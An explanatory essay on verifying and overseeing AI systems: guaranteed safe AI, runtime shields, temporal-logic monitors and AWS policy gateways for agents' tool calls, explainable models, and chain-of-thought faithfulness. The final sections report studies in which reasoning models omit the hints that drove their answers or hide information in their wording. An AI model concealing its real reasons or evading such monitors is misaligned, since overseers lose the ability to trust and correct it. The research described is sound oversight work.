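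Researchers can also change the model to make it easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) substitutes a short symbolic program for one GPT-2 mechanism that handles quotation marks, and adjusts the rest of the model around the program. The paper then proves several properties of the new mechanism over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. These proofs apply only to the altered model on a narrow task.

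A weaker goal is to bound a probability. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on the chance that a model responds harmfully to a single prompt. Their main advance is in lower bounds, which stay useful even when harm is very rare. A lower bound of one in a million means the model responds harmfully at least that often, which is a good reason not to release it. To show that the model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound that covers prompts nobody has written yet.

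Current language models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2 small. For now, someone who must keep a language model from ever outputting a certain string should block it outside the model, which takes a few lines of code.

### Why "causes no harm" is a different kind of property

Even a much faster verifier would need a specification, and many important properties are not statements about a network's numerical inputs and outputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a car that must slow down whenever a stop sign appears in front of it. To state this as a property of a network, an engineer would have to define "a stop sign appears" in terms of pixels, for every angle, distance and kind of weather. An engineer who could do that could program the detector directly instead of training one.

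Xie and colleagues propose using a second network to define what counts as a stop sign. They train it separately, then try to prove that the first network brakes whenever the second detects a sign. This makes the property precise enough for existing tools. The proof would only show that the two networks agree, so if snow makes both miss a sign, the car can drive on without violating the specification. Xie and colleagues recommend training the two on different data to reduce shared errors.

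"Stop at stop signs" is a property of one picture and one response, but harm also depends on what happens after the output. Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer, "You can switch the kettle on now." This is safe if the kettle is dry and dangerous if water has leaked into its base. The words are the same either way, so no bound on the chatbot's output can distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one. A proof that the advice is safe would need a description of kettles, water, electricity and what the customer is likely to do next.

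### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general approach to this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

- A **world model** describes how the system's environment behaves and how the system's actions affect it.
- A **safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable in that model.
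- A **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, suppose a learned controller drives a robot that carries parcels around the shop's warehouse. In the world model, the brakes take effect within 0.5 seconds and then slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second. Obstacles stand still, and a laser detects them from 3 metres away. The specification is that the robot never hits an obstacle. At speed v, with braking rate a, the robot needs this distance to stop:

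distance = 0.5v + v² / (2a)

At 2 metres per second, that is 1 + 1 = 2 metres, which is less than 3. The verifier then has to prove that the controller never exceeds this speed and always brakes when the laser detects something. Existing tools can often prove at least the first part, because it is a limit on a network's output.

### Objections to each component

Critics of the proposal mainly doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. In the warehouse, spilled washing-up liquid might cut the braking rate to 0.5. The robot would then need 1 + 4 = 5 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle, even though the proof has no errors.

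Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this. They want the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The engineer could assume a slippery floor everywhere and limit the robot to 1.5 metres per second, since 0.75 + 2.25 = 3 metres, but the robot would then drive a quarter slower on dry days. Caution is much more restrictive where people are involved. A world model for a chatbot would have to cover everything its readers might do with an answer. If it allowed for all of that, almost no useful answer would be provably safe, and if it left things out, the guarantee would not cover them.

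The specification can be too weak, like the one for `DayTotal`. If it only forbids collisions, a robot can satisfy it while permanently blocking a fire exit. Specifications also contain choices about who bears which risks. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme based on the proposal, gives the example of limiting how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. Somebody has to choose that limit and decide what counts as harmful, and Ammann treats how the people affected should take part as an open problem.

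The competition results show that a verifier can work for small controllers and that nobody has one for a frontier language model. Ammann acknowledges that finding a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", so the plan is to use a neural certificate instead. A ball in a bowl eventually comes to rest because its energy keeps falling, and engineers can prove that a controller is stable by finding some quantity that falls in the same way. Ammann would train a second network to compute such a quantity, and a small, trusted program would then check that the quantity has the required property. Checking the certificate is usually much easier than finding it.

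The competition had a benchmark of this sort for a drone's controller. Of its 80 claims, α,β-CROWN proved 68 and refuted 12. But those proofs represent the drone with a small neural network that researchers trained to imitate the equations of drone flight. Using the network made verification easier but the world model less accurate.

### Whether narrow domains are enough

Supporters can answer most of these objections by limiting what they try to guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model only has to describe as much of the world as the specification and the setting require. A warehouse robot's model, for example, doesn't need a theory of human psychology. Engineers can measure how slippery the floor gets, rope off the area and use a laser instead of a camera, so that no part of the proof depends on recognizing objects in pictures. Ammann also wants software to monitor whether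 new observations still fit the world model, so the robot could slow down if the software detected poor braking.

This reply seems right for machines when engineers already understand their physics, and some of those machines are very valuable. But a guarantee for a robot doesn't transfer to a chatbot or other general-purpose assistant, which is what most people now mean by AI. Even a narrow domain can include things that physics doesn't describe. The flow of electricity through a power grid follows well-known equations, but demand depends on what millions of people do. In one competition benchmark, neural networks predict how to run a grid, and its designers note that the changes in demand they test do not exactly match physical laws.

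Another objection is that a guarantee for one system doesn't stop anyone else from using a system without one. The original proposal for the British programme answered this objection, but later events undermined that answer.

### What the UK programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in places such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Showing this was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

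The programme has since changed course twice. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the skills the team was supposed to develop would probably emerge anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

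It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get equally dangerous systems elsewhere. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient to unverified AI.

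Its results so far are mostly tools, models and early applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

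The move to cybersecurity fits the argument for narrow domains. Designers build a processor to follow a written description, so a proof about software starts with a far more accurate world model than a proof about a warehouse floor or a patient. Even that model can omit behavior that matters for security, as the Spectre attacks showed.

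## Checking an AI agent's actions before they take effect

No verifier can yet prove that a large language model will never choose a forbidden action, but a separate program can check each action the model proposes and block the forbidden ones. This is called a runtime check because it happens while the system is running, before an output or action takes effect. Companies increasingly use such checks on AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps by operating other software.

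AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the check belongs at the point of action. A language model only produces text. It can't move money until an ordinary program reads that text and runs the "tool" it names, such as the shop's payment system. The request to run a tool, known as a tool call, looks something like this:

```
tool:    ProcessRefund
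order:   4417
amount:  230
reason:  "Customer says the kettle arrived broken"
```

A program can compare 230 with the shop's limit of 200 exactly. Checking the pages of reasoning that led to the call would be much harder, because a model can express the same intention in many ways and may not write down what produced its choice. The "reason" field is also hard to check, because a rule can require text there but can't establish that the kettle is broken.

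### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed a runtime check called a "shield", placed between the learner and its environment. Software derives the shield from a specification and a model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

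A shield has to check more than one step ahead. Suppose the shop's warehouse robot moves in whole squares. Each turn, it can raise or lower its speed by one square per turn, or keep it the same, and then it moves. It is travelling at two squares per turn and has two free squares between it and a shelf.

| Action | This turn | Next turn, if it brakes | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Moves three squares and hits the shelf | | Forbid |
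| Keep speed | Moves two squares and ends up next to the shelf | Moves one square and hits the shelf | Forbid |
| Slow down | Moves one square | Stops with one square to spare | Allow |

A check that considered only the current turn would allow the robot to keep its speed, and a collision would be unavoidable by the next turn. To prevent this, the software starts with a list of every situation in which the robot has hit something. It adds each situation from which every available action could lead to one already on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The shield then allows only actions that can't lead to a listed situation. If the robot starts in a situation that isn't on the list, the shield always has a safe action to replace an unsafe one.

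The model of the environment must include every situation that matters to the specification and every possible result of each action. It doesn't need to include probabilities, rewards or a description of the learner, which may be a neural network of any size. As with the world models of guaranteed safe AI, the guarantee covers only what the model includes.

Such models also grow quickly. A robot with 100 possible positions and ten speeds can be in 1,000 different situations, and five such robots together can be in 10¹⁵. Nobody has a usable model of this kind for a customer service agent, because it would have to predict how customers behave.

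### Rules about sequences

Many rules for office work concern only what the agent does and in what order, so checking them doesn't require prediction. Suppose the shop lets its agent read private customer records and email suppliers. Either action is fine alone, but the shop doesn't want the agent to email anyone outside the company after it has read a private record.

Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every step from now on", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

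□(read → □¬send)

In words, it is always the case that if the agent reads a private record, it never sends an outside email from then on. A program can enforce this by keeping track of what the rule still requires. Until the agent reads a record, the whole formula still applies. Afterward, only □¬send matters. The monitor therefore needs just two states:

| What the rule still requires | Agent asks to read a private record | Agent asks to send an outside email | Anything else |
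|---|---|---|---|
| □(read → □¬send) | Allow, and move to the state below | Allow | Allow |
| □¬send | Allow | Block | Allow |

This monitor stores one fact, no matter how long the agent runs. Unlike the robot's shield, it doesn't need a model of the environment, because the agent can always comply by not sending the email.

Blocking actions can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. The agent could always pay later, so a monitor can never establish a violation. Adding a 30-day deadline lets the monitor detect a violation, but blocking other actions still doesn't get the invoice paid.

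### Combining temporal logic with language models

Some rules, such as "Greet the customer warmly before discussing the order", concern events that no field in a tool call records. For these rules, Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label what has happened at each step, for example whether the agent has greeted the customer. A monitor then applies the rule's temporal formula to the labels.

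The researchers tested this on agents in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking from a recipe and carrying out school science experiments. The agents had instructions to obey certain rules but sometimes broke them. The researchers compared ways of finding the violations in the logs, with 40 runs for each method. In every setting, small language models that only labelled events for the monitor did better than the largest models when those judged the logs themselves. Giving the judges a perfect list of what was true at each step didn't reliably help, so reasoning about order and time accounted for much of their difficulty.

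The comparison somewhat favours the monitor. The correct answers came from the same monitor running on perfect labels, so a mistake in translating a rule into logic couldn't count against the monitor. Some of the judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old models now.

In a separate experiment, models read artificial logs of random events and had to decide whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the events, and eventually did little better than guessing. The frontier models did well with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but when the rule was more complicated, their accuracy fell as the gap grew. Newer models will probably manage more complicated rules too, but tracking whether an agent has read a private record still takes less computation with a two-state table.

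Alamdari and colleagues also tried to prevent violations. Their system repeatedly samples what an agent might do over the next three steps and runs the monitor on each possible future. If too many of these futures break a rule, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the prompt of what the rule still requires.
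- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

For every combination of model and setting, at least one of these three methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The best method varied, so a developer would have to test all three. Some violations still occurred because a model chose every action. For a clear-cut rule like the one about emails, blocking the call is better.

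The monitor is provably sound, meaning here that its verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always right, but only if every label is correct. One wrong label can affect everything that follows. For example, if the labeller misses the moment when the agent reads a private record, the monitor stays in its first state and allows every later email. This is a good reason to write rules about tool calls wherever possible, since the monitor can read the tool's name directly instead of relying on a model's interpretation.

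### Permission policies in use

Companies already check agents' tool calls with permission policies, which state who may do what. Amazon announced one such service, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, in December 2025. It checks calls at a gateway, a program through which an agent's requests must pass to reach its tools. The policies are in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. Here is a version of one of AWS's examples with the shop's $200 limit, slightly simplified:

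```
permit (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount <= 200 };

forbid (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate + 90 days < now };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request, and the "resource" is what they want to use. The gateway allows a call only if some `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does:

| Tool call | Decision | Why |
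|---|---|---|
| Refund $150 on a 10-day-old order | Allow | The `permit` rule applies |
| Refund $230 on a 10-day-old order | Deny | No `permit` rule applies |
| Refund $150 on a 120-day-old order | Deny | The `forbid` rule overrides the `permit` rule |
| Delete a customer's account | Deny | Nobody wrote a `permit` rule for it |

The last row illustrates default denial, where the gateway refuses any action nobody has approved. This is safer than a list of forbidden actions, because the people writing the rules don't have to think of every harmful action.

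The gateway checks the values in the call, but some of those values come from the model. In another AWS example, a customer's membership tier comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter. The order date above, however, is an input to the tool, so the payment system should compare it with its own records.

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. This makes decisions fast and lets a solver analyse a whole set of policies before they take effect. AWS describes a policy that allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An employee then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. This change loosens the policy, although it looks like a restriction. A discount on 73 limited-edition items used to fail and would now succeed. The solver shows that the new policy is more permissive, so a reviewer can catch the mistake before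 the policy takes effect.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system for running agents in isolation, includes a "policy prover" for similar analysis. An operator sets a boundary, such as "no agent may change the customer database". The prover either proves that everything the policy permits stays within the boundary or finds a permitted action that crosses it. These two outcomes correspond to the `unsat` result and the counterexample in the refund example. The proof covers the permissions represented in the prover's model, including those that an outside service adds.

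#### Giving the gateway a memory

Cedar can't express the rule about private records, because it considers each request alone. In August 2026 AWS released an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example that permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved it within the past hour. The approval must match both the stock and the number of shares, so an approval for ten shares doesn't cover a sale of 100. In slightly simplified form, the shop's rule would be:

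```
forbid (principal, action == "SendOutsideEmail", resource)
when temporal { formerly within 24h "ReadPrivateRecord" };
```

This establishes less than the temporal logic formula because AWS limits the time window to 24 hours and the rule covers only events in the same session (a series of requests that share an identifier). The shop can therefore conclude only that the agent won't send an outside email within 24 hours of reading a private record in the same session.

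Rules with memory are also harder to write correctly. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap and three $2,000 transfers arriving together. A rule that adds up requests denies the third, but one that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished yet. A solver would help find such mistakes, but Cedar's analysis tools don't work on the temporal conditions. AWS gave this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language.

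### AWS Greenlight

AWS launched Greenlight as a preview on December 1, 2026. It combines a language model that drafts rules with a solver that checks them and a gateway that enforces them. Pogorelec describes the process, which would go roughly as follows for the shop:

1. The agent starts with no access to any tool or network address, and the shop decides which connections to allow.
2. The shop selects documents such as its refund procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. A language model drafts policies from them.
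3. A solver looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. It might flag that the agent can both read private records and email suppliers.
4. The shop's staff see which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and approve or reject it.
5. The gateway checks every tool call against the approved policies. It runs outside the agent, which can't change them.
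6. Later, the shop can supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for staff to approve.

AgentCore Policy already enforced rules outside the agent. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), thinks the main advance is in step 3. He says the solver considers every order in which the agent could call its tools and looks for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. If this works well in practice, it would supply much of the analysis that Dogwood lacked.

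Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that companies will have to test each rule only once. That is reasonable for the solver's part, as long as the rules and tools stay the same. But one test isn't enough to show whether the rule is a good one, and the shop may discover a problem only when an unusual customer turns up.

*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, promoted the service by calculating how a 0.1% error rate adds up over 1,000 steps. But Greenlight stops only errors that break a rule. If the agent refunds $80 to the wrong customer, the call goes through because the amount is under the limit.

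There is little evidence yet of how well the service works for customers. Pogorelec reports that LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to use it to check agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks, and wants a record of why each decision was made. Delta Air Lines plans to verify that its agents follow airline policies. Useful evidence would include how many forbidden calls the gateway stopped, how many legitimate ones it blocked and how much time staff spent on the rules.

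### What the guarantee assumes

A gateway can guarantee that it blocks every tool call it receives that breaks the approved policies. The company must make three more assumptions to conclude that the agent never does what the company wanted to forbid.

**The checks assume that every relevant action passes through the gateway.** According to Dickson, AWS's documentation states that Greenlight's access analysis covers the gateway a customer names and doesn't establish that the agent has no other route. For temporal policies, AWS requires the gateway and all its targets to be in the same account and region. A company therefore needs an inventory of everything its agents can reach, and no solver can produce one from the policies alone.

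Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools report truthfully. Suppose the shop permits refunds only after an identity check, and the checking tool returns "verified" for the wrong person. The gateway will correctly apply the rule to a false report. The identity checker is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the gateway's own software and its record of past events.

**The rules must be right.** Platzer's objection is that a solver can't establish that the rules match what the company meant. The main protection is therefore the human approval in step 4. Dickson notes that at many companies part of the policy is unwritten and known only to a few long-serving employees, so no model can read it.

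These assumptions are substantial, but they are much easier to investigate than the behaviour of a large language model, because an engineer can list network connections and test an identity checker.

### Blocking legitimate work

A company also has to measure how much useful work its policies prevent. Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, ten of them forbidden. If the gateway stops all ten but also blocks 1% of the legitimate calls, about 100 of its 110 daily blocks are mistakes. Employees who review the blocks may start approving everything, as doctors did with prescription alerts.

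Wrongful blocks, like errors, add up over long tasks. At the same 1% rate, and if the blocks are independent, about 18% of tasks that need 20 legitimate calls will have at least one wrongly blocked. Having a person approve every step would be even slower, and AWS warns that it leads to "approval fatigue".

The rule about private records will probably cause many such blocks. An agent that looks up a customer's address in the morning can't email a supplier about kettle prices that afternoon in the same session. *Tether* (2026) points out that Dogwood doesn't track where the contents of each file came from. With that information, a checker could let through an email whose contents had nothing to do with the record. But once a model has read a private record, anything it writes might draw on that record, so a cautious checker would still have to block some harmless emails. The shop could avoid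 most of the problem by giving the two jobs to separate agents, only one of which can read private records.

AWS lets companies run a temporal policy in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. Dickson recommends starting this way, naming a person responsible for each rule, and having a human approve any irreversible action until the rules have proved reliable. This seems sensible, although a few weeks of logs can miss busy periods such as Christmas, and the policy provides no protection in this mode.

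The robot's shield can always substitute a safe action, whereas a gateway usually refuses the action, which can leave a job half done. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a $150 kettle for a $250 one. The agent cancels the original order, which the policy permits, and then tries to place the new one, which the gateway refuses because it exceeds a spending limit. The customer ends up without a kettle even though the gateway applied the rules correctly both times. The shop could prevent this by giving the agent a single "exchange" tool that checks the new order before cancelling the old one.

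## Which explanations report the real grounds of a decision

When a gateway blocks a refund, it can report the rule it applied, and that rule is the actual reason for the block. An explanation of a learned model's decision can sound just as convincing but have little to do with how the model reached it.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to Ana, who earns $40,000 a year, owes $18,000 and missed one payment in the past year. She may want to know the bank's real grounds, or mainly how to get the loan.

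### Five explanations of one refusal

If the bank decides by explicit rules, it can give Ana the derivation:

```
1. Approve only if income is at least $45,000    rule 4
2. Income is $40,000                             payslip
3. Refuse                                        from 1 and 2
```

This explanation is faithful because the program reached its decision through these steps, as MYCIN did. It shows Ana which condition she failed, but if the program stops at the first failure, it doesn't check the remaining conditions. Ana could then raise her income to $45,000 and be refused again because of her debt.

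The bank could instead use a readable scoring model, with points that an algorithm has learned from past loans:

| | Points | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Each full $5,000 of income | +1 | +8 |
| Each full $3,000 of debt | −1 | −6 |
| Each missed payment in the past year | −2 | −2 |
| Total | Approve at 1 or more | 0 |

Here the model itself is the explanation, so Ana can work out from it that she needs to raise her income by $5,000, cut her debt by $3,000, or wait until the missed payment is a year old.

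Other banks use models too complicated for anyone to read, often called black boxes. One way to explain such a model is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for the result. Many attribution methods compare the applicant with a baseline. The scoring model is simple enough to show how much the baseline matters:

| | Ana | Average customer nationwide | Ana's difference | Average customer in Ana's town | Ana's difference |
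|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +8 | +11 | −3 | +9 | −1 |
| Debt | −6 | −5 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Missed payments | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Ana's main problem is her income when she is compared with the national average, but her debt when compared with her town. Both calculations are correct, and neither shows how much improvement would be enough.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a bank might tell a loan applicant, "With $5,000 more income, you would have been approved." The bank can confirm this by running the model again with the new figure. But "With $3,000 less debt, you would have been approved" is equally true, and the bank chooses which explanation the applicant sees.

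Finally, a language model could read the application, refuse it and write that Ana's debt is high for her income. This is the easiest of the five explanations to read, but the text alone doesn't show whether her debt affected the decision.

| Explanation | Is it faithful? | Can Ana understand it? | Does it help her act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from rules | Yes | Yes at three lines, probably not at 300 | Yes, though she may fail other conditions too |
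| Readable scoring model | Yes | Yes, if it has few inputs | Yes, she can compare every route to approval |
| Feature attributions | It depends on the method and baseline | The list is easy to read, but its meaning isn't | A little |
| Counterfactual | True if the bank has checked it, but only part of the grounds | Yes | Yes, if she can make that change |
| Language model's stated reasoning | Sometimes | Yes | Only if it is faithful |

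### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that banks, courts and hospitals mostly shouldn't use models that need a separate explanation. The argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* goes roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box comes from a second, simpler model, which can't match the first one everywhere. If it did, the bank could use the simple model and discard the black box.
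2. The people affected can't tell which explanations are wrong.
3. An interpretable model, meaning one whose form lets people follow how it works, supplies its own faithful explanation.
4. On structured data with meaningful features, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use an interpretable model whenever one performs as well.

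The first premise is right about models that imitate a whole black box, and even a very good imitation can mislead. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model that imitated COMPAS, found that race mattered in the imitation, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that the original computes without it. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

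The bank can verify a counterfactual without imitating the model, so the premise doesn't hold for every explanation. Rudin replies that counterfactuals don't let people combine the model's result with what else they know. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see which factors it uses may not realize this. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that Ana is about to start a better job needs to know how much weight the model gives to income, and one counterfactual gives only a rough indication of that.

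Complexity also makes clerical errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Rudin's best-known evidence is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

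```
if age 18-20 and male                          predict arrest
else if age 21-23 and 2-3 earlier offences     predict arrest
else if more than 3 earlier offences           predict arrest
else                                           predict no arrest
```

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, the resulting rules had about the same error rates as COMPAS.

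This shows that courts didn't need COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't mean matching the best learned model. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest no better than interpretable ones, but re-arrest may be hard for any model to predict. In another of Rudin's examples, a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

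More recent evidence is mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network for tabular data. It beat conventional interpretable models on nearly every data set, so those models gave up some accuracy. XNNTab matched XGBoost, a popular black-box method that combines many decision trees, on two data sets and was slightly behind on three others. Rudin's premise therefore looks roughly right for tabular data, provided developers put real effort into the interpretable model.

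A readable model can still be unfair. The Florida rules predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record. Anyone can see this and object, which is an advantage over COMPAS. *FlagGAM* (2026), which describes readable rule-based models for uses such as credit screening, warns that the rules may reflect bias in the data and that nobody should treat their thresholds as causes without checking them. For example, Ana might gain a point by reaching $45,000 without becoming more likely to repay.

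Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organization must prove that no such model exists. This would probably almost eliminate black boxes from such decisions, as the paper predicts, because nobody can examine every model that someone might build. Rudin's weaker proposal would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It seems more practical because it requires only an experiment.

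### Photographs and text

The argument is much less convincing for images and language, where a pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning is far ahead in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

The usual explanations of image models are poor. They are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the result. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, the first explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the second why it might be a flute. They look essentially the same, because a map shows which parts of the picture the network used but not how it used them.

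A language model can read a business plan better than any short list of rules can. If a bank used the language model only to extract facts for a scoring model, the explanation would faithfully describe how the bank got from those facts to its decision, and Ana could at least see and dispute a wrongly recorded missed payment.

### When attribution methods disagree

A bank that keeps its black-box model can choose from many attribution methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that leading methods often explained the same prediction differently, and that practitioners had no established, principled way to choose between them.

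*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that that work covered six methods and four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order of importance, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

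The same paper argues that most reported disagreements are less alarming than they look, because the methods compute different quantities. Ana's two baselines, for example, rank income and debt in opposite orders, although nobody disputes how the scoring model works. Disagreement shows that a method is unstable only if the results differ when the output, the baseline and the other settings are the same.

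This defends the mathematics well, but it doesn't help Ana much. A letter that lists "income" as the main reason probably won't mention a baseline, and a bank that doesn't want to discuss a factor could pick a method that ranks it low. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. That would make the letters more consistent, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

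### Whether reasoning models mention what changed their answer

Many language models now write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. Researchers usually can't observe a model's real reasons, so they give it a reason and test whether the chain of thought reports it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a note that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

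In that 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

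The exact percentages depend on the classification method. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones.

Ana would probably see only the model's final answer, and that is less informative than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both parts for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the answer:

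| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

These figures may overstate how often the model identified the hint as its reason, since a keyword in the reasoning doesn't prove that it did. Even so, an auditor with access to the reasoning would have found some trace of the hint in nearly 88% of cases, while a customer reading only the answer would have found one in about 33%.

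A bank could run the same kind of test by changing one detail that shouldn't matter, such as Ana's postcode. If the decision changes but the explanation still mentions only her debt, the explanation isn't faithful.

#### The newest models

Hint tests catch only one kind of unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

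- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. Hint tests look for this.
- The model needs the extra steps of computation, but the words it writes don't reflect that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer suffers.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Researchers reword the reasoning and check whether performance drops.

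Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports tests for all three. Anthropic's recent system cards (the safety reports companies publish with new models) still show some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Outsiders can't easily check such results because developers often show users only a summary of the reasoning.

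There are also reasons for optimism. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than models without reasoning training. Some researchers argue that a model can't easily hide reasoning it must write down to solve a problem. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on 11 models from six families and found that it generally held. But in a separate comparison of hint types, the need for written reasoning didn't predict how often models mentioned the hint. The argument is also of little help with loan decisions, because a capable model can probably refuse Ana without writing anything down first.

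*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one decision helps a second model predict what the first will do in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model tested. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. These explanations therefore contain real information about how a model decides, but nobody should rely on a single one, because even for the best models about two-thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

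Language models are worse at describing exactly where their own decisions would change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked seven models for counterfactuals to their own predictions about people's income, then ran each model again on the altered data. The prediction flipped in 86% to 100% of cases when the models could change as much as they liked, but in only 11.8% to 65.1% when they had to make the smallest change that would work. Newer models may do better, but a bank has no reason to rely on the model's guess, because it can try $45,000 itself and see whether the model approves the loan.

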